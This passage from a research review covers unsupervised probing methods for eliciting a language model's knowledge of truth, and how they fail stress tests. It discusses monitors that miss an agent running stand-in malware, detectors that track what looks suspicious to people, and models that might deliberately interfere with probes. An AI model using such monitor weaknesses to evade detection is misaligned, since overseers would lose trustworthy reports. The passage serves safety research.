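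Laurito and colleagues also found that their method, cluster normalisation, did not make probes less sensitive to the prompt. On a set of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions, CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt, 73% after an instruction to interpret claims literally and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, it was right 65%, 74% and 76% of the time. A probe trained on correct answers scored 81% with all three prompts, which suggests that the activations contained the relevant information each time and that the prompt changed how prominent it was. The researchers conclude that cluster normalisation can remove a distraction but can't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it attributes to someone else.

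In a later test, however, cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or principal component analysis when Canavan and colleagues added a professor's opinion to maths problems as a distraction. This may be because Alice's opinion was always one of two words, which sort easily into two clusters, whereas the professor's answer was a different number for each problem.

### Stress tests in 2026

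That test was a small part of a broader study that Canavan and colleagues published in February 2026. They argued that earlier evaluations had flattered unsupervised methods, because the datasets were balanced, contained only questions with definite answers, and had no feature more salient than truth. They built datasets without these advantages and tried a range of methods on them:

- prompting, either directly or with examples, including bootstrapping;
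- unsupervised probes, namely CCS and principal component analysis;
- *easy-to-hard* probes, trained on correct labels for a much easier task, which here was judging whether one number is larger than another.

They used bootstrapping in place of internal coherence maximization (ICM).

The first tests used school maths problems from GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B was given one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem and had to identify the correct one. A randomly chosen solution also had a distracting feature that was unrelated to whether it was correct.

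| Added feature | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's stated answer agrees with the solution | Drops by more than 10 points for most methods |
| The solution has extra exclamation marks and other punctuation | Changes by less than 5 points for most methods |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | Changes by less than 2 points for most methods |

Canavan and colleagues explain the order by salience, since agreement with an expert is probably more prominent to a language model than grammatical tense. They didn't measure salience separately, so this explanation partly restates the result. Measuring how much the activations vary with each feature, before training any probe, would test the explanation.

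Two further datasets needed no planted distractions. One consists of political statements from a fact-checking website, each with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods gave labels that fitted stance better than correctness. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all of them still did, and the only exceptions combined many probes from principal component analysis.

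Lack of knowledge could explain part of this failure. Checking a politician's claim often takes facts that a model of this size may not have learned, while the wording usually reveals which side the claim comes from. This explanation is less plausible for the results on the other dataset, which consists of comments on news articles, some toxic and some sexually explicit. Recognising explicit comments doesn't require obscure knowledge, yet when the prompt asked about them, the labels from every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

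### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

People often need these methods to find something rare, such as an attack among thousands of harmless actions. Normalisation can weaken the signal for truth when the answers are unbalanced, so this effect should be strongest when the claims in the training set are all correct or all incorrect.

On the maths data, this prediction was only half right. CCS and principal component analysis did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on a balanced set, but they did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. Perhaps the model represents correct solutions similarly, while incorrect ones range from obviously wrong to nearly right and so still vary in how true they seem.

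A more realistic test used 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands. In some, GPT-4o mini carried out a task honestly, and in others it also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except an easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 0.87. That probe wasn't trained on the command sequences, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. The same kind of probe scored 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

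Even these scores may be too high, because a method might have distinguished the safe sequences from the malicious ones partly by style. A weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

The last challenge mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, for example that the law should recognise the right to bear arms as part of personal liberty. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this by

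relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G stands for the scores on maths, P for the scores on politics, and μ for the average of each. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two. Three simple cases show how it behaves:

| Scores on maths | Scores on politics | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
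| Half +1, half −1 | All +3 | 18% |

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. CCS mostly separated maths from politics, as in the last row, while bootstrapping treated political claims as though they were factual. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers correct, though no fact in the data favoured them over the conservative ones. Bootstrapping found a coherent point of view that the model already leaned towards and labelled answers to match it with confidence.

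The researchers acknowledge that this mixture is artificial, since few real datasets combine school maths with gun policy. The Llama models date from 2024, so newer models might do better on some tests, for instance because they know more political facts. That knowledge alone would not make truth the most salient feature.

### Combining probes, and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine 128 or 256 probes, taken either from random directions or from the leading principal components, in the hope that some would track the right concept even if the most salient one didn't.

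A probe doesn't indicate which of its answers means "true", so adding many probes together could cancel them out. To avoid this, the simplest version reverses each new probe's answers if they disagree with the probes so far on at least half of the examples. What the combination tracks then depends on the majority of the probes. If most of the salient directions relate to politics, so will the combination.

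The other remedy adds the easy task, whose labels determine which answer means "true" and penalise any probe that fails to tell whether one number is larger than another. The researchers added the easy-task loss to the CCS loss, and also used easy-task performance to weight the probes in a combination. Under this weighting, a probe that ranks true easy statements above false ones 90% of the time gets about 55 times the weight of one that does so half the time. But if one probe of the first kind were combined with 127 of the second, it would have only about 30% of the total weight.

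Labels on easy questions can't rule out a feature that matches the truth on those questions but differs from it on hard ones. A plain comparison of two numbers includes no one's opinion, so a feature like "what the professor says if there is a professor, and otherwise the truth" gets every easy question right. The imagined reporter that gives whatever answer a person would give also matches the truth on easy questions. To exclude such features, the researchers would have to suspect them in advance and label examples that expose them, for example ones in which the professor is wrong.

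Neither remedy was reliable. Combinations of principal components avoided the political labels on the fact-checking data but not toxicity on the news comments. Some of the same combinations ranked maths solutions poorly in the mixed dataset. Rescaling the probes to have equal influence made the results worse. The strongest result for easy labels, the 0.87 on command sequences, came from a probe trained only on the easy task, and it depended on the larger model.

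The study left out several other approaches, including fine-tuning and consistency rules richer than the one CCS uses, so it leaves Hänni's proposal largely untested. It also did not consider models that deliberately interfere with the methods.

### Failures that nobody notices

In all these experiments the researchers had the correct answers, so they could see that a method had labelled statements by party. Someone who needs an unsupervised method usually doesn't have those answers, and labels that follow party would look much like labels that follow the truth. Both sets would be consistent and confident, the prompt would have asked for factual correctness, and the CCS loss could be as low for a party probe as for a truth probe.

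Comparing several methods would not necessarily help. On the political statements, prompting, CCS, principal component analysis and the easy-to-hard probe all leaned the same way, which a user might have taken as confirmation. All four depend on what is salient in the same model, so they tend to share mistakes.

Including some statements with known answers would expose the crudest failures, because labels unrelated to factual correctness have about a 1 in 84,000 chance of getting at least 40 of 50 such statements right. But people must be able to check these statements, so a feature that matches the truth wherever people can check it and human opinion everywhere else would still pass.

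Other internal measures are imperfect substitutes for correct answers. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes an attempt to measure several habits that keep models from finding the truth, such as confirmation bias and inconsistency. It reports that a consistency score like the one in ICM closely follows a public ranking of chatbots, but that ranking reflects which answers users prefer, not which are correct. When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time, and none of it made forecasts more accurate.

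Canavan and colleagues consider using unsupervised methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A detector might do well on standard benchmarks but, in use, sort actions by how suspicious they look to a person. It would then report few violations, as would a working detector if there were few to find. The difference might become clear only after a missed violation had done serious damage.
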